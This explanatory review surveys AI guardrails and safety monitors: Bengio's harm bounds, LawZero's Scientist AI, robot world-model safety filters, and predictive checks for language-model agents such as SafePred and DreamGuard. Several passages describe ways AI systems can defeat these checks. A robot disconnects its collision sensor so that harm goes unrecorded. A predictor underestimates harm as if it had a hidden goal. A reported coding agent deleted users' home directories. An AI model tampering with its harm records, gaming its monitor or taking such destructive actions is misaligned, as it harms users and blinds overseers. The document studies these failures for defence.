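Taking more risk earned more reward until agents died early enough to cut episodes short, which began to happen at C = 0.1 with a high α. Even the check that used the true hypothesis allowed many deaths at that limit, because C applies to each action separately. An agent that takes a 10% risk 25 times has a 93% chance of dying.

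The experiment doesn't show that the cautious rule works better than the simple average. With an intermediate α, the cautious rule sometimes gave less reward and more deaths than the average, and sometimes the reverse. Its advantage is the guarantee, but each list has a prior of only 1/1,024, so guaranteeing a failure rate of at most 5% would require an α below about 0.00005. At that setting, the check would presumably reject almost every arm.

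In a separate test, the agent pulled arms at random and no arm was off limits. For larger values of α, the rule overestimated the risk much more often than the guarantee requires. But when an arm's true chance of exploding was 50%, a large α usually led the rule to underestimate it. The overestimates came from less dangerous arms, so the high overall rate of overestimation hid the rule's failures on the more dangerous ones.

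### If the truth is not among the hypotheses

None of these bounds holds if the agent gives the true hypothesis a prior of zero. Suppose a coin is fair, but the agent considers only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 70% of the time or that it does so 30% of the time. A five-head lead over tails makes the 70% hypothesis about 69 times as likely as the other, and a five-tail lead does the opposite. A fair coin keeps producing leads in both directions, so the agent will forever swing between near-certainty in one wrong hypothesis and near-certainty in the other.

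Bengio, Cohen and colleagues point out that with independent data, the posterior still concentrates on the hypotheses closest to the truth. But these are the hypotheses that best predict the data as a whole, and they can be badly wrong about a rare harm. For the car with the seized brake, even the higher of the two predicted risks may be far too low.

Adding more hypotheses makes it more likely that the truth is among them, but leaves less prior probability for each. With a million equally likely hypotheses, a 5% failure rate requires an α below 0.00000005. Lowering α enlarges the plausible set, which makes it more likely to include a hypothesis that wrongly predicts harm. For example, one hypothesis might fit all the data so far but predict disaster the first time the agent opens a new kind of file. Only opening such a file could refute it, and the check blocks that. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues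 leave over-caution as an open problem and suggest that a mentor could demonstrate harmless actions.

They also suggest using partial explanations, like the stories people tell about what could go wrong with a plan. This might remove the need for a single hypothesis that is right about everything, but they have not derived a bound for this approach.

### Calculating the posterior

An obvious objection is that the guarantee assumes the hardest part is already done. The slot machine had 1,024 hypotheses, few enough to calculate the posterior exactly. A world described by 300 yes-or-no facts has more than 10⁹⁰, far too many for that. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose training a neural network to estimate the posterior directly. They acknowledge that finding the plausible set is much harder, because before each action the check has to search for the most alarming hypothesis that still counts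 as plausible.

Estimating the posterior also removes the protection against a planner's search. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues ask how designers could make sure the agent has not learned to find loopholes in the risk estimator.

Bengio replies in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail* that more computing power brings such estimates closer to the exact posterior without more data. More computing power could therefore make this kind of check safer, whereas in most catastrophic scenarios it makes AI more dangerous. But it can't make the exact posterior match the world more closely. Every check in the slot-machine experiment had the exact posterior, yet the agent generally earned less under the check that used the posterior average than under the one that used the true hypothesis.

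### Faulty records of harm

The check learns from records what counts as harm, and those records can be wrong. Suppose a warehouse robot has a collision sensor. Under one hypothesis, H = 1 when a collision happens, and under another, H = 1 when the sensor records one. While the sensor works, both hypotheses make the same predictions, so no amount of data changes their relative probability.

Suppose the robot disconnects the sensor and drives into a shelf. The log shows no collision. If the "happens" hypothesis assigned this log entry a probability of 1% and the "records" hypothesis assigned it 99%, the odds shift by a factor of 99 towards the wrong definition of harm. After a few such events, the check would treat driving with the sensor disconnected as safe. The guarantee does not prevent this, because it concerns the hypothesis that generates the data, and the data now contain only recorded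 harm.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues offer a partial answer. If α is small enough, both hypotheses are very likely to be in the plausible set for as long as the sensor has worked correctly. If tampering also counts as harm under the correct hypothesis, the check can block the first attempt to tamper. It can't prevent the sensor from breaking by accident, because there is no proposed action to block.

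### LawZero's guardrail

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, in 2025 to build AI that is safe by design. It has received CAN$300 million from the governments of Canada and Germany, according to The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026). Its immediate goal is to build a guardrail that companies could attach to existing AI models, as The Logic's *The small team in Montreal trying to save the world from AI* reports.

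*Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) sets out the theory behind Scientist AI, a system containing a predictor that estimates the probability of statements in ordinary language. The predictor is trained to approximate the posterior given a fixed dataset. The dataset distinguishes "someone claimed X" from "X is true", so that the predictor learns to explain what people write instead of imitating it. Training never rewards a prediction for its effects on the world, which removes one incentive to manipulate people.

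The guardrail withholds an answer if releasing it would raise the predicted odds of harm too much compared with withholding it. It calculates these odds from the average over the posterior rather than the highest figure in a plausible set. In the folder example, suppose the chance of harm is 1% if the agent leaves the folder alone, and the limit is a tenfold increase in the odds. Deletion raises the average chance to 6.3%, a 6.7-fold increase in the odds, so the guardrail approves it. The plausible-set figure of 50% would be a 99-fold increase, above the limit. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues recommend a safety margin to allow for errors in estimating the posterior, but even an exact average can understate the risk in this way.

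Their main theorem addresses the further danger that training might produce a predictor that repeatedly underestimates harm in a coordinated way, as if it had a hidden goal. The probability of this is at most C_bad × R_shell. R_shell is the largest share of dangerous predictors among randomly initialised ones with similar training error, and C_bad is the most that training can multiply that share. They imagine a mental-health chatbot causing a harm that requires its guardrail to misjudge 100 messages for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors made each error and the errors were independent, one in 10²⁰⁰⁰⁰ predictors would make them all.

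They present that number only as an illustration, and the theorem does not assume independence. A single misconception about one kind of message could cause thousands of these errors at once, so the true share could be far larger. They also say that neither factor can be calculated directly in practice. Experiments could show that a proposed value of R_shell is too low, but could not on their own prove that it is high enough.

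One objection is that nobody can calculate the posterior exactly and the data are finite. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues answer that their accuracy guarantees apply in the limit of enough data and computing power, and that until then the system should leave a margin for error and withhold answers when it is very uncertain. Doing this requires a reliable estimate of the predictor's error, which is hard to get when a model is confidently wrong.

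Another objection is that a predictor's answers might not reflect what it has worked out internally, a problem known as eliciting latent knowledge. Their design makes the system express its intermediate reasoning as statements, whose estimated probabilities feed into the final answer. Anyone can then inspect the reasoning, and training penalises inconsistencies in it. They concede that this only partly solves the problem, because the network could hold information it can't express in such statements.

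The theorem also measures safety against the posterior, not the real world. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues say that the theorem does not settle whether the data contain enough information for the posterior to reflect the relevant hazards. LawZero's *An AI that Predicts but has no Hidden Agenda* (2026) likewise excludes one-off honest mistakes from its argument. Even a perfectly honest predictor could therefore approve a harmful action if its world model is wrong. *AI Safety* (2026) proposes combining Scientist AI with independent verification and operational controls.

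The safety case contains no experiments, and its proposed tests of the assumptions remain future work. *CORA* (2026) tests a guardrail for agents that operate phones. The guardrail uses conformal calibration instead of rival hypotheses and had an executed-harm rate of 2.4% at 90% coverage.

LawZero's rule also assumes that withholding an answer is the cautious option. Bengio, Richardson and colleagues note that when the guardrail judges actions, the agent needs a conservative default to use if the guardrail rejects one. In the slot-machine experiment, the episode ended when the check rejected every arm. A car at 10 m/s can't stop immediately in the same way, so it keeps moving while the check rejects its options.

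## Robot safety filters that allow for a wrong world model

A robot that can't safely stop needs a fallback policy for when its safety check rejects an action. In most filters for camera-guided robots, the fallback and the safety value that triggers it come from the same learned world model, so an error in that model can delay the switch to the fallback or make the fallback itself fail. Since 2025, researchers have proposed a series of filters that depend less on the model being right, each designed to address a weakness in earlier ones.

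### A safety value learned in imagination

Nakamura and colleagues call their image-based filter LatentSafe. It learns its safety value and its fallback together, by trial and error inside the world model. Each practice run starts from a real recorded observation and continues with imagined steps. For a simulated car, the limit is 25 steps, because longer runs would drift too far from the data. The fallback takes the action that is safest according to the learned values. The robot can learn without any real failures beyond those already in the recordings.

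In one simulated task, a robot arm had to lift a green block from between two red ones without knocking either over. The arm's own policy knocked one over in 36% of 50 runs. LatentSafe reduced this to 20%, and the arm completed the task in all the other runs. Another filter, which estimated the risk of failure, reduced it to 22% but left 70% of the runs unfinished.

The filter also worked on the real arm with the open bag of sweets. The researchers trained a policy on demonstrations in which a person lifted the bag by its closed end. They had sealed the opening for these demonstrations, so the policy never learned that lifting an open bag this way spills the sweets. Without the filter, the policy frequently spilled about 85% of the sweets. With the filter, all but one of the spills were under 5%.

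To test the effect of missing data, the researchers retrained the simulated car's model on recordings that contained no right turns. The new filter classified a state as unsafe if only a right turn could avoid the obstacle. These were false alarms, but missing data can also leave a real danger undetected.

### Counting unfamiliar predictions as failures

The imagined car that drove into an obstacle and reappeared somewhere safe shows how this happens. The safety Bellman equation treats the jump as an escape route, so states in front of the obstacle get a high safety value. The fallback could even learn to steer towards the obstacle.

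Seo and colleagues designed UNISafe to remove such escape routes. It adds a number u to the state, which measures how much an ensemble disagreed about the step that led there. The margin function becomes

l̃(z, u) = min{ l(z), κ(ε − u) }

Here ε is the highest disagreement the filter accepts, set by conformal calibration, and κ is a positive scaling constant. Suppose κ = 1, ε = 0.3, and a state passes the failure test with a comfortable margin of 0.8. If u is 0.5, the new margin is −0.2, and the filter counts the state as a failure even though its image looks fine.

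UNISafe then learns a safety value from the new margin the same way LatentSafe does. The networks disagree about the step into the obstacle, so that step gets a negative margin, and the safe-looking images that follow can't offset it. Because the low value passes back to earlier states, the filter can steer away from unfamiliar territory several steps ahead, whereas a simple alarm would go off only at the edge. Taking the minimum also preserves an early warning if the disagreement later fades, as Berger and colleagues found it can.

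The main test was a simulated task in which a robot arm pulls the middle block out of a stack of three. The top block must end up resting on the bottom one. Each filter was tested from 1,000 random starts.

| Filter | Failed | Unfinished | Succeeded | Steps overridden |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41% | 1% | 58% | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 30% | 1% | 68% | 7% |
| UNISafe | 20% | 8% | 72% | 38% |
| UNISafe using plain ensemble variance | 18% | 28% | 54% | 51% |

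UNISafe had a third fewer failures than LatentSafe and slightly more successes, but it overrode the policy about five times as often. One in five of its runs still failed. Plain ensemble variance, which Seo and colleagues say mixes in aleatoric uncertainty, led to slightly fewer failures but left more than a quarter of the runs unfinished.

They also tested the filter on a real robot arm playing Jenga, by replaying 50 action sequences that had brought the tower down. The tower collapsed less often with UNISafe than with LatentSafe.

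UNISafe treats everything unfamiliar as dangerous, so it also keeps the robot out of harmless new situations. It misses errors that the networks share. Seo and colleagues also assume that no unknown disturbance occurs while the robot is running.

### Adjusting the threshold while the robot runs

A filter can also respond to errors during use. Adaptive conformal filtering (ACoFi), the method in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference* (Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai, 2026), leaves the learned safety value as it is and changes how high it must be for the filter to approve an action.

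It builds on adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès introduced in 2021 for data that change over time. Instead of setting the threshold once for a chosen miss rate α, it uses a working rate α_t and updates it after every step:

α_{t+1} = α_t + λ(α − err_t)

The threshold is set so that a share 1 − α_t of past errors fall below it. err_t is 1 if the latest error exceeded the threshold (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and λ controls how fast α_t adapts. With α = 0.2 and λ = 0.05, a miss lowers α_t by 0.04, which tends to raise the threshold. Any other step raises α_t by 0.01, so the changes balance when one step in five is a miss.

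The guarantee follows from adding up the updates over T steps:

α_{T+1} − α_1 = λ(αT − number of misses)

Once α_t reaches zero, the threshold becomes infinite and no miss can occur until α_t rises above zero again. So α_t never falls below −0.04. If it started at 0.2, the number of misses never exceeds a fifth of the number of steps by five or more. This argument doesn't need exchangeable data, so it still holds when the world or the robot's behaviour changes. But it limits only the number of misses, which could all come just before a crash.

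The error that ACoFi tracks is a disagreement between two learned estimates. Before acting, the filter has Q, the learned safety value of taking action a in state z. Afterwards, the robot observes its new state z′, and the filter computes the target that training would have used for Q. Leaving out a small discounting term, this is

R = min{ l(z), V(z′) }

The error is Q − R, or zero if R is larger, so it measures how much safer the action looked beforehand than afterwards. The filter adds the current threshold to the safety value it requires for approval.

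Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car whose speed and steering varied randomly, although neither had varied in training. In runs of about 600 steps, the car averaged 17.8 unsafe steps without a filter, 3.4 with a fixed threshold and 2.4 with ACoFi. In a harder driving task with movable obstacles, there were 287 unsafe steps per 1,000 without a filter, 140 with the fixed threshold and 20 with ACoFi at α = 0.1. In that task, the car reached 5.9 goals per run without a filter, but only 1.2 with the fixed threshold and 0.8 with ACoFi.

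However, these tests count a step as "unsafe" when the learned safety value is too low, whether or not there is a collision. The same value function both controls the filter and measures its success. ACoFi's guarantee has this limitation too, because it concerns how often the learned value falls below a predicted bound. Huriot and colleagues call this guarantee soft and say that ACoFi does not certify the fallback as safe. They argue that errors in the learned value can be expected to correlate with changes in real safety.

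The braking example shows how that can fail. Suppose the value function is based on a deceleration of 8 m/s², but the road allows only 2 m/s². The car is 15 m from the obstacle at 10 m/s and brakes for a tenth of a second. The filter predicts that the safety value will stay at 8.75 m. After braking, the car is 14.01 m away at 9.8 m/s, and the value function, still based on 8 m/s², gives that state a value of 8.0 m. ACoFi records an error of about 0.7 m. The true safety value is −10 m, so the learned value is wrong by 18 m. Q and R both contain the mistaken assumption, so subtracting one from the other cancels most of the error it causes.

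### Comparing predictions with observations

Cao and Bansal (2026), in *When World Models Lie*, measure the world model's error directly. At each step, the model has already predicted a state ẑ, and the new camera images give the robot an observed state z. The error is the distance between the two. Their filter then works as follows:

1. Add the latest error to the record and update α_t.
2. Set a radius from the recorded errors, using the adaptive rule, but never let it exceed a cap, q_max.
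3. Predict the state that the proposed action would lead to.
4. Search within the radius around that prediction for the state with the lowest safety value.
5. Switch to the fallback if that value is at or below the approval threshold.

The search starts at the prediction and repeatedly moves in the direction that lowers the safety value, staying within the radius. The cap on the radius keeps the search away from states that don't correspond to anything physical. When the robot starts up, it has no record of errors, so the filter begins with the radius at the cap.

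When the model predicts well, the radius is small and the filter behaves much like LatentSafe. As the model's errors grow, the filter assumes worse outcomes. In one simulated run, Cao and Bansal turned the worst-case state back into an image, which showed a vase toppling over.

The radius takes a few steps to adjust when the error jumps. Suppose α_t is 0.2, the record holds a hundred small errors, and the error jumps to a new, higher level. With the settings above, four misses occur before the radius reaches that level, which takes about a quarter of a second on a robot running at 15 steps per second.

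The method comes with a coverage theorem. With probability at least 1 − α_cal, the share of steps in a run on which the error exceeds the radius is at most

α + α_traj + (max{α, 1 − α} + λ)/(λT)

The constants α_traj and α_cal come from calibrating the cap on recorded runs. α_traj is the share of steps within a run that may exceed the cap, and α_cal is the share of runs that may break that limit. In Cao and Bansal's simulated arm test, α was 0.2, α_traj was 0.1 and α_cal was 0.05. By the theorem, in at least 95% of runs, the error then exceeds the radius on at most 0.3 + 17/T of a run's T steps, which is 47% for a run of 100 steps.

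That limit is loose, and it applies to prediction errors, not accidents. Even when the real next state lies within the radius, the safety value there may be wrong, because it came from the same faulty model. In the braking example, the predicted speed was off by 0.6 m/s. If metres and metres per second are treated as equal units, searching within 0.6 of the next predicted state lowers the safety value from 8.0 m to about 7.1 m, while the true value is still −10 m. The search covers other states the car might be in, but the safety values for all of them assume good grip. In a compressed image state, the same radius might include far more dangerous situations, so only tests can show whether the search is cautious enough.

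The theorem also assumes that the new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs. Cao and Bansal point out that the filter can break this assumption if the calibration recordings contain no recovery manoeuvres. They also say that their method is reactive and gives no formal safety guarantee.

Comparing predicted and observed states misses some errors. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) notes that a safe situation and an unsafe one can share the same compressed state, so the filter makes the same decision for both. If the cameras can't see how the sweets lie in the bag, the predicted and observed states may match perfectly just before a spill. The paper also cites a 2025 proof that a related kind of filter keeps the real system safe if the filter's safety margin is proportional to the model's error. This supports making a filter more cautious as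 errors grow, but a designer has to know how large the error can get to use the result.

### A slippery road, a vase and a tomato

Cao and Bansal compared their filter with LatentSafe, UNISafe and ACoFi, first on a simulated car. They trained the world model on 1,500 drives and then added a slippery area that made the car travel 1.5 times as fast. In the run they describe, the car collided under each of the older filters. ACoFi's error stayed at zero for several steps after the car entered the slippery area, because the car was getting safer according to the learned value. UNISafe's disagreement stayed below its threshold until the collision. A map of the disagreement showed no noticeable difference between the slippery area and the rest of the road.

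This is expected if the networks receive only the car's state and steering, which were familiar from training but now produced a different result. The distance between predicted and observed states rose sharply as soon as the car entered the area, and Cao and Bansal's filter steered the car away in time.

The second test used a simulated arm that had to put a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. With only the model's natural errors, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures and a success rate comparable to the others'. The researchers then created larger mismatches by changing the model's time step from 0.1 seconds to 0.2 or 0.05, and by feeding it camera images up to four steps old. Their filter now had the highest success rate and far fewer failures than LatentSafe and ACoFi.

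UNISafe had the lowest failure rate under these shifts, but it often left the task unfinished because it kept classifying the arm's situation as out of distribution and switching to the fallback until the arm stalled. Cao and Bansal suspect that the networks disagree more often here because the arm's movements and contacts vary much more than the car's. Their own filter also left more runs unfinished than before. They argue that an unfinished run matters less than a failure, since the arm can continue from it but can't repair a broken vase. This holds for a vase on a shelf, but not for tasks where stopping is itself dangerous, such as driving on a motorway.

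The third test was on a real robot arm that used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. The researchers replayed recorded actions and let each of the four filters override them. They used 20 successful and 20 failed recordings for each of three conditions, for a total of 480 runs.

| Condition | Failed throws that the filters rescued |
|---|---|
| Familiar throws | All four filters rescued a significant number |
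| Tomato suddenly jerked out of the pan | Cao and Bansal's filter and UNISafe rescued many; LatentSafe and ACoFi largely failed |
| Camera images ten steps old | Cao and Bansal's filter rescued a significant number; the best of the others rescued half as many |

At 15 steps per second, ten steps is two-thirds of a second. The old images still resembled UNISafe's training images, which may be why its networks' predictions agreed. The replays also made UNISafe look better in one respect, because the recorded actions continued regardless of what the filter did, so the arm couldn't stall as it had in simulation.

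The results are good evidence that observed error reveals some problems that disagreement misses, but weaker evidence about which filter is best overall. Cao and Bansal chose the mismatches, and most of them directly create a gap between prediction and observation, which is what their method measures. Each condition on the real arm also had only 20 failed throws to rescue.

### Warning before an action or evidence after it

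A filter can measure ensemble disagreement before the robot acts. If the networks have seen few wet roads and the camera shows one, their disagreement can make the filter slow the car while there is still plenty of room. The filter may also slow the car on wet roads that are safe, and disagreement gives no warning on a slippery road that looks dry.

Observed error is better grounded because it compares the model's predictions with what happened. But it appears only after the model has been wrong about something the robot did. A car moving at a steady 10 m/s behaves as predicted whether or not the road is slippery, so the error stays at zero until the car brakes. If the car first brakes 15 m from the obstacle and needs 25 m to stop, the error reveals the poor grip too late for the car to stop before the obstacle.

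Observed error is therefore most useful when trouble builds up over several steps, as when a vase tilts before it falls, and least useful when the first wrong prediction is about the action meant to prevent the accident. A filter could use both signals and switch to the fallback when either one looks bad, but it would then have the false alarms of both. Cao and Bansal's comparison doesn't include this combination.

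### Planning where the model is reliable

The filters above look one step ahead and rely on the learned safety value for everything after that. *Uncertainty-Aware Predictive Safety Filters for Probabilistic Neural Network Dynamics* (Frauenknecht, Kesper and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that checks a complete short plan instead. At every step, the filter searches for a sequence of 9 to 15 actions whose first action is as close as possible to the proposed one. Every state the robot might reach along the way has to be allowed, and the plan has to end in a region where the robot can stay safe indefinitely.

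The plan also has to stay where the ensemble is reliable, which the filter measures by the aleatoric share of the total predicted variance. This share must be at least a chosen level, such as 0.9, so the epistemic variance can be at most a ninth of the aleatoric variance. For the car on the doubtful road, the stopping distance had an aleatoric variance of 1 m² and an epistemic variance of 31.6 m², a share of 0.03. The filter would therefore have to find a plan that doesn't depend on braking there.

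The filter surrounds the predicted path with a region meant to cover every state the robot might reach, allowing for random noise and for approximations in the filter's own calculation. The researchers tested these regions in 100,000 random runs of a simulated cart balancing a pole, and the regions contained the actual outcomes. The proof behind the regions assumes that the model has no systematic error wherever the networks in the ensemble agree. This assumption fails if the networks agree but are all wrong, so a hazard like the slippery area could defeat this filter too.

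Frauenknecht and colleagues used a simplified filter for their main tests, which they say breaks the formal guarantees. In simulations of a pendulum, the cart and a drone, it allowed substantially fewer safety violations than an earlier predictive filter that doesn't guard against epistemic uncertainty. Agents learning with the simplified filter earned about as much reward as agents without a filter. However, speed is a serious obstacle. For the drone, the search for a plan took an average of 10 to 26 seconds per step, depending on the training run.

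Stronger guarantees are possible when the designers know the equations of motion except for a few constants. *Adaptive Control Barrier Functions with Vanishing Conservativeness Under Persistency of Excitation* (Gutierrez and Hoagg, 2024) presents a filter that estimates these constants while the robot moves and calculates an upper limit on the estimation error. The paper proves that this limit never rises, and that it shrinks to zero if the robot's motion keeps providing information about all the constants. The filter's extra caution is proportional to the limit, so the caution can fade without making the robot less safe.

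For example, suppose a steady wind accelerates a drone by an unknown amount between −3 and 3 m/s². The estimate of this amount starts at 0, and the limit on its error starts at 3. With suitable settings, the limit halves every half-second of flight, to 1.5, then 0.75. The proof requires equations of the right form, exact measurements, and a known initial range for each constant. A network that predicts camera images has no short list of unknown constants, so a designer can't calculate such a limit for it.

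### Fallbacks learned from the wrong model

Detecting the error in time helps only if the fallback works. LatentSafe, UNISafe, ACoFi and Cao and Bansal's filter all use one world model to learn both the fallback and the safety value. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (2025) describes the same setup for two other tasks, in which practice runs last up to 16 imagined steps. Training was somewhat unstable, so the paper reports results from the best saved version of each policy.

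A fallback learned from a wrong world model may be unsafe, however cautious the filter is about when to switch to it. Even a fairly accurate model gives an imperfect fallback. Nakamura and colleagues started their simulated car from 250 states from which a perfect controller could avoid the obstacle. LatentSafe's fallback avoided it from 240 of them, and a fallback trained on the car's true position and motion avoided it from 246.

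Cao and Bansal's method changes when the fallback takes over but leaves the fallback itself unchanged. Switching earlier gives a poor fallback more room to succeed. On the slippery road, the fallback's model overestimates the grip, but full braking still avoids a crash if the filter switches 25 m from the obstacle. If it switches at 20 m, the car crashes.

UNISafe trains its fallback to avoid unfamiliar states, which should favour manoeuvres that the model predicts well. This helps less once the robot is already in an unfamiliar state, because every nearby state may then count as a failure, leaving the fallback with no clear path to safety. That would be consistent with the arm stalling.

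A fallback is more trustworthy if its safety doesn't depend on the learned model. Frauenknecht and colleagues' theory starts from a controller that already keeps the real system safe near its starting states. But as the robot learns, the filter expands the region it treats as safe, and the original controller may not keep the robot safe everywhere in that region. Their practical version therefore doesn't use that controller as a last resort. When the filter finds no plan, the robot follows the rest of the last plan that worked. If that plan runs out, the filter lets the learning agent's action through unchecked.

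## Language-model agents that predict an action's effects before acting

When a check rejects a software agent's action, the agent can often skip the command and try something else, which is easier than stopping a moving car. But the effects of its actions are harder to quantify. Nobody has a margin function for a sent email or a changed customer record, so developers ask a language model to predict the result in words.

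### Forecasts in words

Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*, use the term "text world model" for a model that predicts in words what, for example, a web page or terminal would show after a proposed action. Some models write out the whole next state, while others describe only the change, which suits web pages because one click usually alters a few elements of a very long page. In text-based simulations with short descriptions, trained models predict about 99% of single steps correctly. Prompting a general-purpose language model for a forecast requires no training data, but Li and colleagues warn that such forecasts are prone to made-up details and poor calibration.

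A system can use a forecast to block an action if the predicted risk is above a threshold, to rank several candidate actions, or to give the agent a warning that it is free to ignore. Many systems combine these uses.

### A delete command with an unset variable

Suppose a coding agent needs disk space and proposes this command:

`rm -rf "$BUILD_DIR"/*`

The shell, the program that runs the command, first replaces `$BUILD_DIR` with the variable's value. If the value is `/project/build`, the command deletes old build files. If nobody has set the variable, the shell replaces it with nothing, so the command becomes `rm -rf /*` and deletes every file on the machine that the agent has permission to delete.

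The text of the command is the same in both cases, so the forecast depends on the probability the predictor assigns to the variable being unset. If that probability is 2%, a gate that blocks actions with more than a 5% chance of harm approves the command, although freeing some disk space isn't worth a 2% chance of losing everything. A ranking does better if the agent also proposes `rm -rf "${BUILD_DIR:?}"/*`, which has the same benefit but less risk, because it stops with an error when the variable is unset or empty. A warning might lead the agent to print the variable first, which takes almost no effort and shows whether it is set.

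All three fail if the predictor is confidently wrong. Suppose the agent set the variable two commands ago, but its software starts a new shell for each command, so the variable is no longer set. The transcript still shows the value `/project/build`, so the predictor forecasts a clean-up with almost no risk. If the same language model serves as agent and predictor, it has probably made the same mistake in both roles.

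OpenAI described a real case much like this in July 2026, after its coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.6, had deleted some users' files. In a statement reproduced by Willison (2026), Thibault Sottiaux, who leads the Codex team, said the model usually tried to redefine `$HOME`, the variable that stores the home directory's location, as a temporary directory, then deleted the real home directory by mistake. Most cases occurred when users had given Codex full access without a sandbox (an isolated copy of the system) and without its automatic review of risky actions. Sottiaux said such deletions happen "extremely rarely", according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Acknowledges GPT-5.6 May Accidentally Delete Files, Calls It 'Honest Mistake'*. He didn't say in the statement what the model expected the command to do, but the attempted redefinition suggests that it took `$HOME` to mean the temporary directory.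 In the case described in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671*, a sub-agent assigned to review work reportedly made the mistake.

### SafePred

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2026), in *SafePred*, built a predictive check for agents that operate a computer. They had seen an agent change a computer's main Python version to get one project running, which looks harmless at the time but breaks other programs that need the old version.

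At each step, SafePred gives a language model the current screen as text, the task, the plan, up to seven recent steps, the proposed action and a list of safety rules. The model predicts the next screen and, separately, the action's later effect on the task. It skips the steps in between because errors would build up if it simulated them. It then lists the rules the action would break, and a fixed formula turns that list into a risk score. If the score is too high, the agent gets an explanation, revises its plan and proposes another action. SafePred can compare several candidate actions, but in the main tests the agent proposed only one at a time.

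The agent in those tests was GPT-4o, and the predictor was Qwen3-Max. OS-Harm tests agents on desktop tasks where they might cause harm, and WASP tests whether they obey instructions planted in web pages.

| Check | OS-Harm: followed the rules | OS-Harm: completed | WASP: followed the rules | WASP: completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.0% | 22.0% | 54.8% | 63.1% |
| Rules shown to the agent | 92.0% | 17.0% | 89.3% | 61.9% |
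| HarmonyGuard, which judges only the current step | 93.0% | 24.0% | 92.9% | 76.2% |
| SafePred | 99.0% | 35.0% | 97.6% | 97.6% |

On WASP, showing the agent the rules, without any forecast, raised compliance by 34.5 points, which was most of the safety gain. SafePred's advantage over HarmonyGuard was larger in completed tasks than in compliance.

The best evidence that the forecasts matter comes from the OS-Harm tasks with delayed risks. Compliance on these tasks was 93.2% without a check, 100% with SafePred, and 93.1% when Chen and colleagues removed SafePred's long-term forecast. But judging from the percentages, there were only about 44 such tasks, so the difference is three tasks. Results also depended on which model made the predictions. One alternative to Qwen3-Max did about as well, but with four others, compliance on OS-Harm was 92% to 94% and the agent completed at most 24% of the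 tasks.

### DreamGuard

Large language models are slow to forecast an action's effects. In *DreamGuard*, Lin, Yu and colleagues (2026) timed SafePred at 7 to 19 seconds per call, depending on the benchmark. Their own check takes 25 milliseconds on average because it doesn't generate text. A frozen language model turns each observation and action into a list of numbers, which a small recurrent network uses to update a state of fixed size. The network then predicts the next state and derives two scores from it, one for immediate harm and one for risk that builds up over the run. Risk could build up, for example, if an agent finds an internal file, moves it to a shared folder and then creates a public link, even though each step looks routine.

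DreamGuard blocks the action if the immediate score exceeds one threshold and holds it if the combined evidence exceeds another. Lin and colleagues set both thresholds by conformal prediction on safe runs from one benchmark, SafetyDrift, which they also used for training. They applied the same thresholds to three other benchmarks.

| Benchmark | DreamGuard: unsafe runs caught | DreamGuard: false alarms | SafePred: unsafe runs caught | SafePred: false alarms |
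|---|---|---|---|---|
| SafetyDrift | 96.3% | 3.7% | 37.0% | 44.4% |
| AgentDojo | 76.9% | 29.4% | 33.5% | 5.1% |
| ASB | 74.2% | 13.6% | 37.5% | 1.2% |
| ASSE-Security | 77.2% | 9.8% | 14.7% | 30.8% |

On SafetyDrift, DreamGuard intervened an average of 3.6 steps before the first harmful action. The SafetyDrift percentages match counts out of 27, so one run changes them by almost four points. On AgentDojo, the false-alarm rate was about eight times as high, as expected when the new runs are not exchangeable with the calibration runs. Lin and colleagues suggest recalibrating on data from the setting where the check will be used.

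SafePred's poor results in this table seem to conflict with Chen and colleagues' results, but the two teams measured different things. Chen and colleagues measured what an agent did when SafePred could give reasons for rejecting an action and prompt the agent for another. This table shows only whether SafePred raised an alarm during a run.

When Lin and colleagues scored the current state instead of the predicted next state, false alarms on ASSE-Security rose from 9.8% to 25.4% and detection fell slightly. Predicting the next state therefore seems to help, even for a model trained directly on examples of harm. In a live test with GPT-5.1 as the agent, DreamGuard had a safety rate of 72.9% and kept 90.4% of the agent's usefulness. DreamGuard can't suggest a safer action, so a false alarm interrupts the task.

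### When prediction did not make agents safer

Zhao and colleagues (November 2026) varied how much forecasts could influence the agent's decisions. In one condition, the agent had no forecasts. In another, it could consult a predictor but was free to ignore its forecasts. In the last, a gate checked each eligible action and returned blocked ones for revision, much as SafePred does. The agent and the predictor were normally the same language model.

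The researchers tested four models on HarnessAudit, a set of digital tasks such as filing a compliance report, and IS-Bench, a set of simulated household tasks. The HarnessAudit safety score runs from 0 to 100 and falls when an agent uses tools or data it shouldn't. For IS-Bench, the table gives the share of runs in which the agent finished the task and passed every safety check.

| Agent | Digital safety: no forecast | Digital safety: optional forecast | Digital safety: gate | Household safe success: no forecast | Household safe success: gate |
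|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 76.8 | 73.4 | 85.1 | 23.0% | 22.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-Flash | 69.5 | 70.1 | 72.2 | 20.4% | 33.0% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 64.4 | 62.5 | 74.5 | 28.3% | 21.2% |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 72.5 | 75.1 | 78.3 | 27.5% | 26.0% |

The gate raised the digital safety score for all four agents, but it lowered task completion by 8.4 points for GLM and 4.7 for GPT. Completion changed little for the other two. The gate used 6.3 times as many tokens as running the agents without a forecast on the digital tasks, and 3.2 times as many on the household tasks.

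The household results were mixed, and some of the differences may be noise. GPT-5.6-Terra's safe success fell from 27.5% to 22.0% when it had the option to consult the predictor, even though it never did. If a 5.5-point gap can appear without any predictions, only Gemini's gain from the gate is clearly larger than noise.

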